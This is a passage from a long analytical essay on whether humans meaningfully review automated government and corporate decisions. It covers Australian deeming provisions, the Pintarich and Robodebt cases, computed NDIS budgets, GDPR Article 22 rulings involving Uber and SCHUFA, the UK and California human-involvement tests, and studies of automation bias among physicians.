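Officials can thus override IPIC, but doing so takes more work than accepting its recommendation. Suppose that accepting takes one minute and rejecting takes five. A caseworker who doubts 12 of the 60 recommendations she receives in a day would need 48 extra minutes to reject all 12. She will probably spend the time on those she is sure are wrong, but she will be tempted to accept those she only suspects are wrong, especially when her manager counts finished cases. Privacy International feared that officials would rubber-stamp recommendations for this reason.

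Making officials explain why they reject the tool's recommendation can reveal faults in its rules, and makes it harder for a caseworker to ignore a sound recommendation out of laziness or prejudice. These are good reasons to require an explanation, but they also apply when a caseworker accepts a recommendation, since she can be lazy or prejudiced then too.

The difference also affects what an investigator can find out later. A written rejection is good evidence that the official considered the case and changed the result, but the steps required for an acceptance leave no such evidence. The Home Office therefore collects explanations only when the official's influence is already obvious, not when someone might reasonably doubt it.

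The Home Office describes IPIC as a rules-based workflow tool that suggests the next case or action. It says a caseworker reviews every recommendation and must weigh it on its individual merits. It declined to comment when the Guardian asked whether the procedure favoured accepting the recommendations. The department's description sets out a duty, which caseworkers may well fulfil, but recommendations based on simple rules can be as easy to rubber-stamp as those produced by machine learning.

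Requiring officials to explain each acceptance in a sentence would even out the effort somewhat, but a hurried official could paste in the same sentence every time. Chinook's notes generator already lets Canadian officers do this with refusals. A requirement to name the fact in the file that justified the action would be harder to evade, because a supervisor could look it up.

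## Australia: laws that treat a computer's decision as an official's

Canada's immigration department and Britain's Home Office both maintain that a member of staff considers each case. Australian ministers often don't need to claim this, because Parliament has passed laws that let a computer program make decisions that legally count as the minister's or a senior official's. Lawyers call such a law a deeming provision because it requires courts to treat something as having happened whether or not it did.

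By 2024 Australia had 46 provisions that let computers make official decisions, Brennan, Sacher and Santow write in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (2026), a University of Technology Sydney submission to a Senate committee. They write that Parliament added these provisions piecemeal, many without any safeguards. European data protection law, by contrast, restricts some decisions unless a person plays a meaningful part in them.

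### What the deeming provisions do

Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the Secretary, the official who heads the department, to arrange for computer programs to be used "under the Secretary's control" for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions under social security law. A decision that a program makes under this arrangement "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". HWL Ebsworth's *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021) reproduces the section.

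Section 495A of the Migration Act gives the immigration minister a similar power. Parliament added it in 2001, according to LSJ's *Computer says no*. The extract in Migration Alliance's *DIBP administrative decisions by computer* (2014) shows that, besides making decisions, a program can exercise the minister's powers, comply with the minister's obligations and do "anything else related to" these tasks. In 2012 a senator asked what the legal authority was for SkillSelect, a program that invites skilled workers to apply for visas. The Department of Immigration and Citizenship's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012) cited section 495A, on the grounds that issuing an invitation was one of the minister's powers.

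Suppose a program stops a woman's benefit, and a letter tells her the Secretary has decided to stop it. The letter is true in law even if she proves that the Secretary had never heard of her and that nobody in the department had opened her file. Section 6A does not require anyone to have done anything about her case, so the letter is not evidence that anyone did.

A deeming provision goes further than the Carltona principle, because in a Carltona case a civil servant has considered the matter. It also differs from the presumption of regularity, which a challenger can defeat with evidence of what officials actually did. The woman could still argue that the Secretary never arranged for the program to make this kind of decision, or that the program was outside the Secretary's control. She could also argue that the decision was wrong, and if the program misread her income, the mistake is legally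 the Secretary's.

The best argument for these laws is that they make it clear who is answerable, so a department can't blame its software, as the American government's lawyers tried to blame ChatGPT for the cancelled humanities grants. The laws also do little harm when a decision requires no judgment, because a clerk would reach the same answer more slowly. Brennan and colleagues give the example of a benefit that goes to everyone listed as a citizen in a certain database.

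The provisions differ in how they deal with a computer's mistakes. Section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953* (AustLII, 1953) allows the responsible person to replace a computer's decision if satisfied that it is "incorrect", but someone has to notice the mistake first.

Australia's Department of Home Affairs said that computer-assisted processing had included decisions to grant visas, but that a human officer always made the decision to refuse one, according to The Koala News' *Home Affairs confirms computer-assisted processing used in student visa system*. Section 495A lets the minister arrange for programs to make decisions, and its wording does not limit that power to grants. So when the department says an officer refused a visa, it is making a factual claim about its own practice, and an applicant would need the same kind of evidence to test it as in Canada.

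### Pintarich: a letter that was not a decision

Joseph Pintarich, a businessman who was late with four years of tax returns, could not rely on a deeming provision. In November 2014 he owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. The office's handling of this request led to the Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

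1. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart who could use certain powers in the name of a Deputy Commissioner of Taxation. He discussed it with Pintarich and the accountant by telephone.
2. Pintarich recalled Celantano telling him that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". Celantano's note recorded that Pintarich should pay the tax itself "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest. Pintarich asked for the arrangement in writing so that he could show it to his bank.
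3. Celantano typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter and sent it from another place. He did not read it first.
4. The letter, dated 8 December 2014, had a Deputy Commissioner's name at the bottom. In it the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January, and described this "payout figure" as including interest.
5. Pintarich's bank lent him the money on the strength of the letter, and he paid on time.
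6. The Tax Office told him that he still owed the interest. In May 2015 it demanded $344,604.90, and it later described the December letter as "issued in error".

The sum in the letter was about $318,000 less than Pintarich's total debt. Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest got into the letter, and testified that there were "hundreds of template letters around". He had the legal authority to cancel all the interest but thought an internal policy limited him to $75,000.

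In May 2016 the Tax Office agreed to cancel part of the interest, partly because its letter had led Pintarich to borrow. He went to court, arguing that the office had already cancelled nearly all the interest in December 2014 and could not decide the question again. He lost at trial and appealed.

All three appeal judges read the letter as Pintarich did, as an offer to settle the whole debt. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest requires "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of it. The letter expressed a conclusion that no official had reached. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich more time to pay and to consider the interest later, and nobody else had looked at the request. There was therefore no decision to cancel the interest, and the Tax Office was free to decide the request in 2016.

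The evidence for this was good. Celantano had made his note before any dispute arose, and he went on reviewing the request for months after sending the letter. However, only the Tax Office knew what he had been thinking, and a person who receives such a letter cannot know whether anyone did the thinking it implies. The last of the Morgan cases shielded an official from questions about his thinking, but here the government relied on an official's account of his own thinking to avoid being bound by a letter sent in a superior's name.

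Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the court should ask whether the office had acted within its normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano was doing his job, had the authority to cancel the interest and had caused the letter to go out. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking. That official has made a decision, even if it isn't the one he intended. Kerr also pointed out that the bank might not have lent the money without the letter.

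The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such a situation "unlikely to arise very often". Kerr doubted this because departments were relying more and more on automated systems. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", and that requiring a human mental process might soon be "an artefact of the past". Kerr is more convincing about frequency, since a faulty template can put the same unintended sentence into thousands of letters. The majority's safeguard was that a court would usually want evidence before accepting that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion. This offers less protection than it seems to, because in many cases the only witness will be an employee of the department that wants to withdraw the letter.

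The ruling leaves open whether someone could hold the Tax Office to a mistaken letter on other grounds. During the appeal, the judges asked whether Pintarich wanted to argue that the letter had created a contract, or that it would be unjust to let the office go back on its word. He did, but they refused to let him because he should have raised these arguments at the trial, where the office could have answered them with evidence.

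A deeming provision might not have helped him either. It would have applied only if the template counted as a program that officials had arranged to use for deciding requests about interest, and it was only a program for writing letters.

Pintarich lost under the majority's test because the letter that nobody had considered was in his favour, but the same test could work against the government in other cases. If an official sends out a computer-generated penalty that nobody has considered, and no deeming provision applies, the recipient can argue that there was no decision to impose it.

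### Robodebt: lawful authority and responsibility

While the Tax Office was disowning its letter to Pintarich, another department was recovering overpaid benefits through a scheme that became known as Robodebt. From 2015 to 2019, the department sent people demands for money that, in many cases, no member of staff had calculated.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated when the income someone reported to the benefits office did not match Tax Office records, and they could ask an employer for the details. Robodebt removed most of these checks. Software found the mismatches and sent people requests to explain them, sometimes years later. If people did not reply or could not find their old payslips, the software spread their annual income evenly over the year.

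Suppose that a man earned $26,000 between July and December, lost his job, and honestly claimed benefits from January to June. The software would calculate his income as:

$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = $1,000 per fortnight

It would then calculate a debt as if he had earned $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, when he had earned nothing. A notice demanding a precise sum implied that the department had established what he earned and when, but the department had only an average.

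The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". An average did not prove that anyone had been overpaid in a particular fortnight, and government lawyers had warned of the legal problem before the scheme began. The commission blamed ministers and senior officials for going ahead with it. Section 6A was already in force, but it could not make the debts valid. It treats a program's decision as the Secretary's, and the Secretary had no power to demand money on the basis of an average.

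### Computed budgets for people with disabilities

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for help for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities, at a cost of over $50 billion a year. Each participant has a plan with a budget. The chief executive of the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) has the power to approve plans and passes it to staff called delegates. Under the older system, software could help draft a plan, but the planner could change the draft before finalising it.

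In December 2025, Lyons's *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* described an internal briefing about a new system for NDIS plans. A computer program would calculate each person's budget from an assessment of their needs and generate the plan. Staff would have "no discretion to amend" the plans. According to an explanation quoted in Carevo's *NDIS Computer-Generated Plans*, the delegate decides only whether to accept the assessment behind the budget or request another.

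A delegate could still influence some budgets. If an assessor records that a man can dress himself, and the delegate notices a medical report showing that he can't, she can ask for a new assessment, and the budget will probably change. But suppose the assessment is accurate, the program produces $60,000, and the delegate believes the budget should be $72,000 because support workers have to drive two hours to reach the participant. She can approve a figure she thinks is wrong or order another assessment that ought to give the same answer. She has the relevant information and perhaps plenty of time, but the program doesn't allow her to enter a different amount.

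The delegate has the legal power to approve the plan but no discretion over the most important number in it, which the budget model sets. This may tempt conscientious staff to find fault with a sound assessment, since that is their only way to change the budget. According to Barrett's *AI in the NDIS*, the NDIA's public position is that trained staff, not automated systems, approve plans. This formal claim could be true of every plan even if no delegate chose an amount.

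One argument for removing planners' discretion is that two people with the same needs should receive the same money, and a planner's generosity or prejudice can prevent that. But a model can fund people with the same needs equally only if the assessment measures whatever makes people's needs differ. CathNews reports that an NDIA executive confirmed to a Senate committee that the new system would also save the agency money.

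The planned limits on appeals make the delegate's position more important. Participants can normally challenge NDIA decisions at the Administrative Review Tribunal, which is independent of the agency. According to CathNews, staff heard at the briefing that the tribunal would no longer be able to change a plan or restore funding, and could only send the plan back for another assessment. The same model would then calculate the new budget. The woman in the example above could win her appeal and receive $60,000 again.

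### What the government changed in 2026

The agency had planned to introduce the new system in mid-2026. In March, Crikey reported on internal documents in which the agency's technology staff warned that the work was off track. The start has since moved to 1 April 2027 at the earliest, according to Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), which accompanied a bill to change the NDIS.

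As the government introduced it, the bill also allowed the agency to automate decisions, including those that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues believed that no earlier Australian law had expressly allowed this. The wording would help the agency avoid the problem in *Pintarich*, where the Tax Office's computer could not supply the mental process that a decision required. Brennan and colleagues wanted the bill to leave discretion to people except where automating it would clearly benefit the person concerned. UTS (2026) warned that the bill would let a program decide someone's support needs, and that the law did not specify what the promised guidance on automation had to contain.

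*Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), an Australian Government fact sheet from July, gives processing claims and payments as its examples of automation. But the explanatory memorandum calls automation "critical" to an agency that also assesses people's needs and prepares their plans. The one change the fact sheet announced to this part of the bill requires the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. This lets people learn that a program will be making decisions, but gives them little time to object.

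Further amendments followed in August. The Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) describes a "very narrow" new power for the chief executive to use "their judgement" to reduce a plan's funding if the participant received compensation after the agency had worked out the budget. This shows that the government was willing to let an official change a computed budget. The agency will also be able to increase funding for people who need continuous 24-hour care if the minister's cuts to certain types of support would otherwise put that care at risk. But neither fact sheet mentions a general power to raise a computed budget when it is too low for one person's circumstances.

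| | What they could do about a computed budget |
|---|---|
| Delegate | Accept the assessment or request another, according to the reported plans |
| Tribunal | Send the plan back for another assessment, according to the reported plans |
| Chief executive | Reduce the funding to account for later compensation |
| Minister | Increase budgets in line with rising prices |

Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to NDIS (2026). The part on automation was due to take effect a week later. The government's summaries of its amendments do not mention restoring the delegate's discretion over the amount or the tribunal's power to change it.

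Older Australians already live with a similar system. Since July 2024 the health department has used a program, the integrated assessment tool, to help set funding for aged care. Brennan and colleagues write that human assessors must accept its results. By March 2026 there had been 834 requests for review, and in April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was looking into the tool. As with the appeals against UnitedHealth, the number of requests can't show how often the tool is wrong, but the rule does show that assessors who disagree with a result have no power to overrule it.

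### The missing general law

The Robodebt commission recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, to replace the practice of writing separate rules into each statute. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on such a framework in late 2024. According to Brennan and colleagues, the department had published no report or recommendations as of 29 May 2026.

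They want the government to check all the existing provisions and to require any new one to identify the decisions it covers, the officer legally responsible for them and the safeguards that apply. Naming the officer would show people whom to challenge, but it would not give that officer any part in the decision. They therefore also ask for "genuine human oversight" of NDIS decisions where automation could reduce people's rights, and for staff trained well enough to review what the software has done.

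## Data protection law: when a person's part in a decision counts

Under an Australian deeming provision, a computer's decision counts as an official's even if no official saw the case. European data protection law restricts important decisions that software makes alone. A company may be able to avoid these restrictions by showing that an employee made the decision, so it has a reason to claim that one did.

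### What Article 22 restricts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for someone or affect them to a similar degree. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person put their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's highest court reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

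These rules cover only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an organization can benefit from claiming that a person took part, even if only formally. Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 loans a month, and the bank pays someone to confirm each refusal. The bank can argue that none of these decisions was solely automated, so it needs no exception and owes the applicants none of the safeguards. European regulators anticipated this argument. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, cites guidelines under which a person's part must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

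The claim can also affect what the applicant can find out. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited this right to solely automated decisions, although Austria's regulator had allowed a request about a partly automated one in 2020. Metikoš prefers the Austrian reading, because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. Under the Dutch reading, a bank may not have to explain its software if it persuades a court that its employee made the decision. The applicant then loses information that could have shown how little the employee contributed.

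### Uber's risk team

The Amsterdam judges were dealing with drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. Four drivers argued that software had dismissed them, and Uber replied that its staff had made the decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* and De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* describe the procedure that the company said it followed:

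1. Software applied dozens of rules to drivers' data to look for signs of fraud.
2. A specialised risk team investigated each alert. Internal protocols told the staff to consider other facts besides the software's information.
3. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account.

The district court accepted this explanation and ruled for Uber. In April 2023 the appeal judges reversed that ruling for three of the four drivers, because Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions about them. The judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. In its messages, Uber accused them of fraud without saying what they had done. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases where the team spoke to a driver after a first warning before deciding whether to close the account.

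Uber's privacy statement weakened Uber's case by telling users that the company made automated decisions when it deactivated people for fraud. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) quotes the judges' conclusion that the staff's part was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

The fourth driver lost this part of the case. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and the judges thought this made human intervention plausible enough. The interview is good evidence that someone gathered facts the software did not have. It is weaker evidence that the interviewer had power over the decision, because an interviewer may have no authority to keep an account open.

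The judges did not find that the risk team had ignored the other three files. Its staff might have spent an hour checking each driver's journeys. But Uber was the only party likely to have records of that work, and it gave the court a description of its normal procedure, much as UnitedHealth's managers did in Minnesota. Figures on how often the team dismissed alerts would have helped. If it had cleared 300 of every 1,000 drivers the software suspected, its work would be hard to call symbolic, even without proof of what it did in these three cases. The judges also considered the team's location in Kraków, Poland, but this is poor evidence because a reviewer can read a file from anywhere.

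Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that Uber later had to pay a penalty of €584,000 for not complying with the ruling. In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a case that began with a complaint to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's summary, *Automated decisions* (2026), says the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud and when it suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. The summary does not mention permanent closures for fraud, which were the risk team's job, so the fine does not establish what that team did. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber will appeal and that the company says its policies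 include human reviews.

### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans, by comparing each person with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions, whereas Uber had said that its own staff decided.

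A court in Wiesbaden saw that this argument could leave her without an explanation from anyone. If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under Article 15. The lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

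In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring* notes that the judges rejected the argument by SCHUFA, the credit agency, that any harm came from the lender's independent decision. The Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, had argued that a score could determine the result in advance and make the lender's part purely formal.

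A lender can still truthfully say that an employee refused OQ's loan, but that no longer settles whether Article 22 applies, because an earlier decision may have involved no person. The Amsterdam judges looked for evidence of what Uber's reviewers did, but in a case like SCHUFA's, a court can find a solely automated decision without knowing whether, or for how long, the lender's employee looked at the file.

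It is hard to tell how strongly a lender relies on a score. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants whose scores are below 600. Its staff may be following the scores, or they may be reading every file and finding that most of these people cannot afford a loan. Comparing applicants just below 600 with those just above would help, since their finances are usually much the same. If the bank refuses 95 per cent of those just below and 20 per cent of those just above, the score is very probably determining the result.

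Such a comparison shows how the bank usually decides, but not how it decided one applicant's case. An employee might follow the score in 97 cases and then spend a morning reviewing the 98th. She would have real influence over that loan, even though the bank generally draws strongly on the score.

### The British test

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and Parliament amended it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The parallel rule for law enforcement, *Automated individual decisionmaking* (2018), uses the same wording and took full effect on 5 February 2026.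 Neither provision defines meaningful involvement.

The Act also reduced what a British organisation gains by naming a reviewer. The organisation can now make solely automated decisions more freely, as long as it tells people about the decisions, lets them respond, and gives them a way to contest the result and obtain human intervention. In most cases, a successful claim that a person decided now only exempts the organisation from these safeguards. Under the earlier law, it could also take the decision outside a general ban. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

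The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* gives 29 May as the consultation's closing date. The ICO still described the text as a draft in June. It intends to use the guidance as a basis for a statutory code of practice, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

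The ICO set out its test most fully in the chapter *Meaningful human involvement* of a report on recruitment. A person must be able to exercise "real influence" over the decision before the organisation applies it, and must have the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". The ICO contrasts such a person with someone who applies the software's result without considering whether it is appropriate. The "real influence" test is slightly looser than asking whether a different judgement would have changed the outcome, because it focuses on what the reviewer was able to do.

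Australia's disability planners have the authority to approve a participant's budget, but under the new system they will have no discretion over the amount. A British reviewer without that discretion would fail the test. In 2019 the regulator also wrote that reviewers should be confident their employer would not penalise them for overriding the software, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that its staff had no such confidence.

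According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the ICO's draft guidance requires reviewers to have real authority, the ability to override the software's output, and competence, which means understanding that output well enough to disagree with it. Slaughter and May's summary, *New ICO guidance on ADM some relaxations but no free pass*, says that reviewers need training and that spot checks are not enough.

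The timing requirement would exclude many arrangements that an organisation could describe as supervised. In Utah's acne pilot, the physician approves the first 100 prescriptions early enough to count. She reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions only afterwards, so by the British test those decisions would be solely automated when the patients received them.

### What the ICO found in recruitment

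Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke to 30 employers that used software to score applicants' answers and skills tests for "fit" with a job, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. Most employers said the scores only supported decisions, because a hiring manager viewed them on a dashboard and chose who went through to the next stage. The ICO concluded that many of the employers were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

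The ICO gives the example of a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager can see everyone's score and answers, and has been trained to review them all. In practice she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button.

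Human involvement can therefore be meaningful for one applicant and absent for another in the same recruitment round. The hiring manager gives her attention to applicants the software rates highly, but those it rates poorly most need someone who might disagree with the rating. Medicare's WISeR pilot has the reverse arrangement, in which software can approve a request but a clinician has to review a refusal.

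The ICO noted that hiring managers and psychologists help design the scoring, but it did not think this was enough, because they do it long before anyone applies and cannot alter a particular person's result. An American judge took a more generous view of the lawyers at Weltman, who had designed a process for sending debt-collection letters. But Article 22A concerns involvement in taking a decision, whereas the judge was deciding whether lawyers had taken a meaningful part in collecting debts.

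Thirty employers are too few to show how common the practice is across Britain, and the evidence about lower-scoring candidates was partly indirect. The ICO "frequently" saw signs that managers were unlikely to review these candidates, but its account does not include logs showing which applications managers opened. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 recruitment professionals, 37 per cent of whom said they automated rejections entirely.

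The findings also cast doubt on official figures about automation. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, reports that 1 per cent of businesses handling digital personal data used automated decision-making in 2024. It notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead, and infers that many of these systems retain some human involvement. But the employers in the recruitment study used much the same label for processes in which nobody properly considered the rejected candidates. The assessment also cites research in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its output, but a manager who only glances at a red score could honestly say that too.

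### California's three requirements

California defines human involvement in more detail. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using the technology have until January 2027 to comply. The rules apply to significant decisions in areas such as loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. A business must tell people in advance that it uses the technology, give them information about it on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

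The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses its output to decide without human involvement. A business can therefore avoid the rules by having someone review the output, but only if the reviewer meets all three parts of the definition of human involvement.

First, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision. Suppose a hiring program gives an applicant 70 points, meaning he scored higher than 70 per cent of the other applicants. A manager who thinks the applicant has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding in the job would fail this requirement. This requirement resembles the British requirement of competence, but is more specific about what the reviewer has to understand.

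She must also review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision. This is the most demanding requirement, and a manager who studies the score for ten minutes without opening the applicant's CV has not met it. The wording seems to require more than access, so it would not be enough for an employer to show that the manager could have opened the CV.

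Finally, she must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Some organisations let reviewers correct only certain kinds of mistake. A manager who may overrule a score if the software misread a date, but not if she thinks the applicant would be good at the job, does not have the authority that the rules require.

The manager in the ICO's example might satisfy the first and last parts of California's definition for every candidate. She would fail the second part for the red candidates because she barely looked at their answers, so the definition and the British test would probably produce the same result.

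California's rules could differ from *SCHUFA* when a reviewer works carefully but nearly always agrees with a score. Earlier drafts also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the regulator removed this from the final version. A Californian lender can now rely heavily on a credit score and stay outside the rules, as long as its employee meets the three requirements. In the EU, the same reliance could make the score itself a decision.

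### What the tests leave out

The Uber ruling, the British guidance and California's definition all concern the reviewer's part in a decision, so they can be compared with the four questions. *SCHUFA* does not fit them, because the lender's reliance on the score matters more in that case than the conditions in which its staff worked.

| | Uber ruling | British test | California's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
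| Relevant inputs | The judges looked for contact with the driver or other signs of individual review | The reviewer must consider whether the result is appropriate | The reviewer must analyse the output and other relevant information |
| Power to change the output | Uber had to explain how staff influenced the result | Authority and discretion | Authority based on the reviewer's own analysis |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but the review must come before the decision takes effect | No minimum |
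| Technical permission | Not discussed | Ability to override | Implied by authority |

None of these rules sets a minimum review time, which is sensible because some decisions take a minute and others take a day. But regulators then have to infer from other evidence that a review was too short. Computer records proved that the debt-collection lawyer Ralph Gulko had a file open for only four seconds. A reviewer working at that speed could hardly analyse all the relevant information, as California requires, but proving how fast they worked would require similar records.

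The larger gap in these laws concerns proof. The GDPR makes an organisation responsible for demonstrating that it handles personal data lawfully, and the Amsterdam judges applied something close to this when they expected Uber to explain its staff's work. This helps people who cannot see how a company reached its decision. But neither Article 22 nor Article 22A specifies what records an organisation must keep of a reviewer's work, and California's definition does not specify who must prove that the reviewer met its three parts.

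In 2019 the ICO suggested that organisations monitor their reviewers and flag those who routinely agree with the software and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its results. Those reviewers' decisions may then count as solely automated. Under this approach, a low override rate is a reason to ask for more evidence, which a careful reviewer who agrees with good software can provide from her notes. Companies therefore have a reason to keep such notes, since without them even a careful reviewer's decisions may count as solely automated.

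### The burden on routine decisions

Strict tests can make ordinary decisions slow and expensive. If an employer receives 5,000 applications and a manager spends six minutes on each, the reviews take 500 hours, or more than twelve weeks of full-time work. Much of that time may be wasted on applicants who lack a licence the job requires. People are also inconsistent, and the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) lists more uniform decisions as a benefit of automation. In its assessment of the draft guidance, the regulator cites a survey in which 34 per cent of larger British firms named regulatory compliance as one of the main barriers to adopting AI.

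But these laws do not require a person to review every routine decision. They apply only to significant ones, and the ICO says that summarising a meeting, for example, would usually fall outside them. British law also lets the employer admit that software rejects applicants and apply the safeguards instead of having a person review each case. If 200 of the 5,000 people contest the result and each review takes half an hour, the reviews will take 100 hours. The strict test prevents the employer from avoiding both genuine review and the safeguards by paying someone to click through rejections and telling applicants that a person considered them.

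The safeguards protect only people who contest a decision, and many will not, especially if the employer's letter gives them no reason to suspect a mistake. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal against its batch denials. A good automated system with honest notices may still be fairer than a bored manager, but someone would have to check its rejections regularly, including those that nobody contested.

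This choice is harder to offer in the EU, where an organisation that admits to solely automated decisions must fit one of Article 22's exceptions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite the article in its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would state when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank could then more easily admit that software decides on its loans, and would have less reason to employ someone to confirm the refusals.

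The 2016 wording remains the law unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt the proposed change. The proposal keeps the phrase "based solely on automated processing" and does not define how much a person must do for a decision to fall outside it.

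## Experiments: how often professionals correct wrong machine output

The answer to all four questions is yes for a reviewer who meets California's definition of human involvement and has plenty of time and a button for rejecting the result. She may still approve a result that she would have recognised as wrong if she had worked alone. Researchers have measured how often professionals make this mistake by deliberately giving them wrong output. In one American county, a software fault created much the same situation.

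### Physicians who approved faulty drafts

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians answer messages that patients send through a clinic's website. A physician reads the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it. Biro and colleagues simulated this work in a study published by npj Digital Medicine in 2025. They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington and asked each to review 18 AI-generated replies, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

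- a mistyped medication name;
- out-of-date advice about COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot; and
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only five noticed the problem with the reply about the child. One physician corrected all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply with an error in it.

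Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. An investigator who found those edits in a log would know that the physician had worked on the message, but not whether she had checked the medical advice.

The reported results do not include physicians who answered the same messages without a draft, some of whom might also have overlooked the blood clot. The study is therefore stronger evidence that physicians can approve drafts with serious errors than that AI caused them to miss those errors.

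Afterwards, 15 of the 20 said they believed the drafts were safe to use. At least 14 of those 15 had just sent a faulty reply to a fictitious patient. A reviewer's sincere statement that the software is safe, or that she would notice its mistakes, is therefore weak evidence that she notices them.

### Physicians who received faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with a comparison group, which Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual reference sources.

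Half the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the reasoning and the final diagnosis without knowing which group an answer came from.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after statistical adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 percentage points |
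| Main diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 percentage points |

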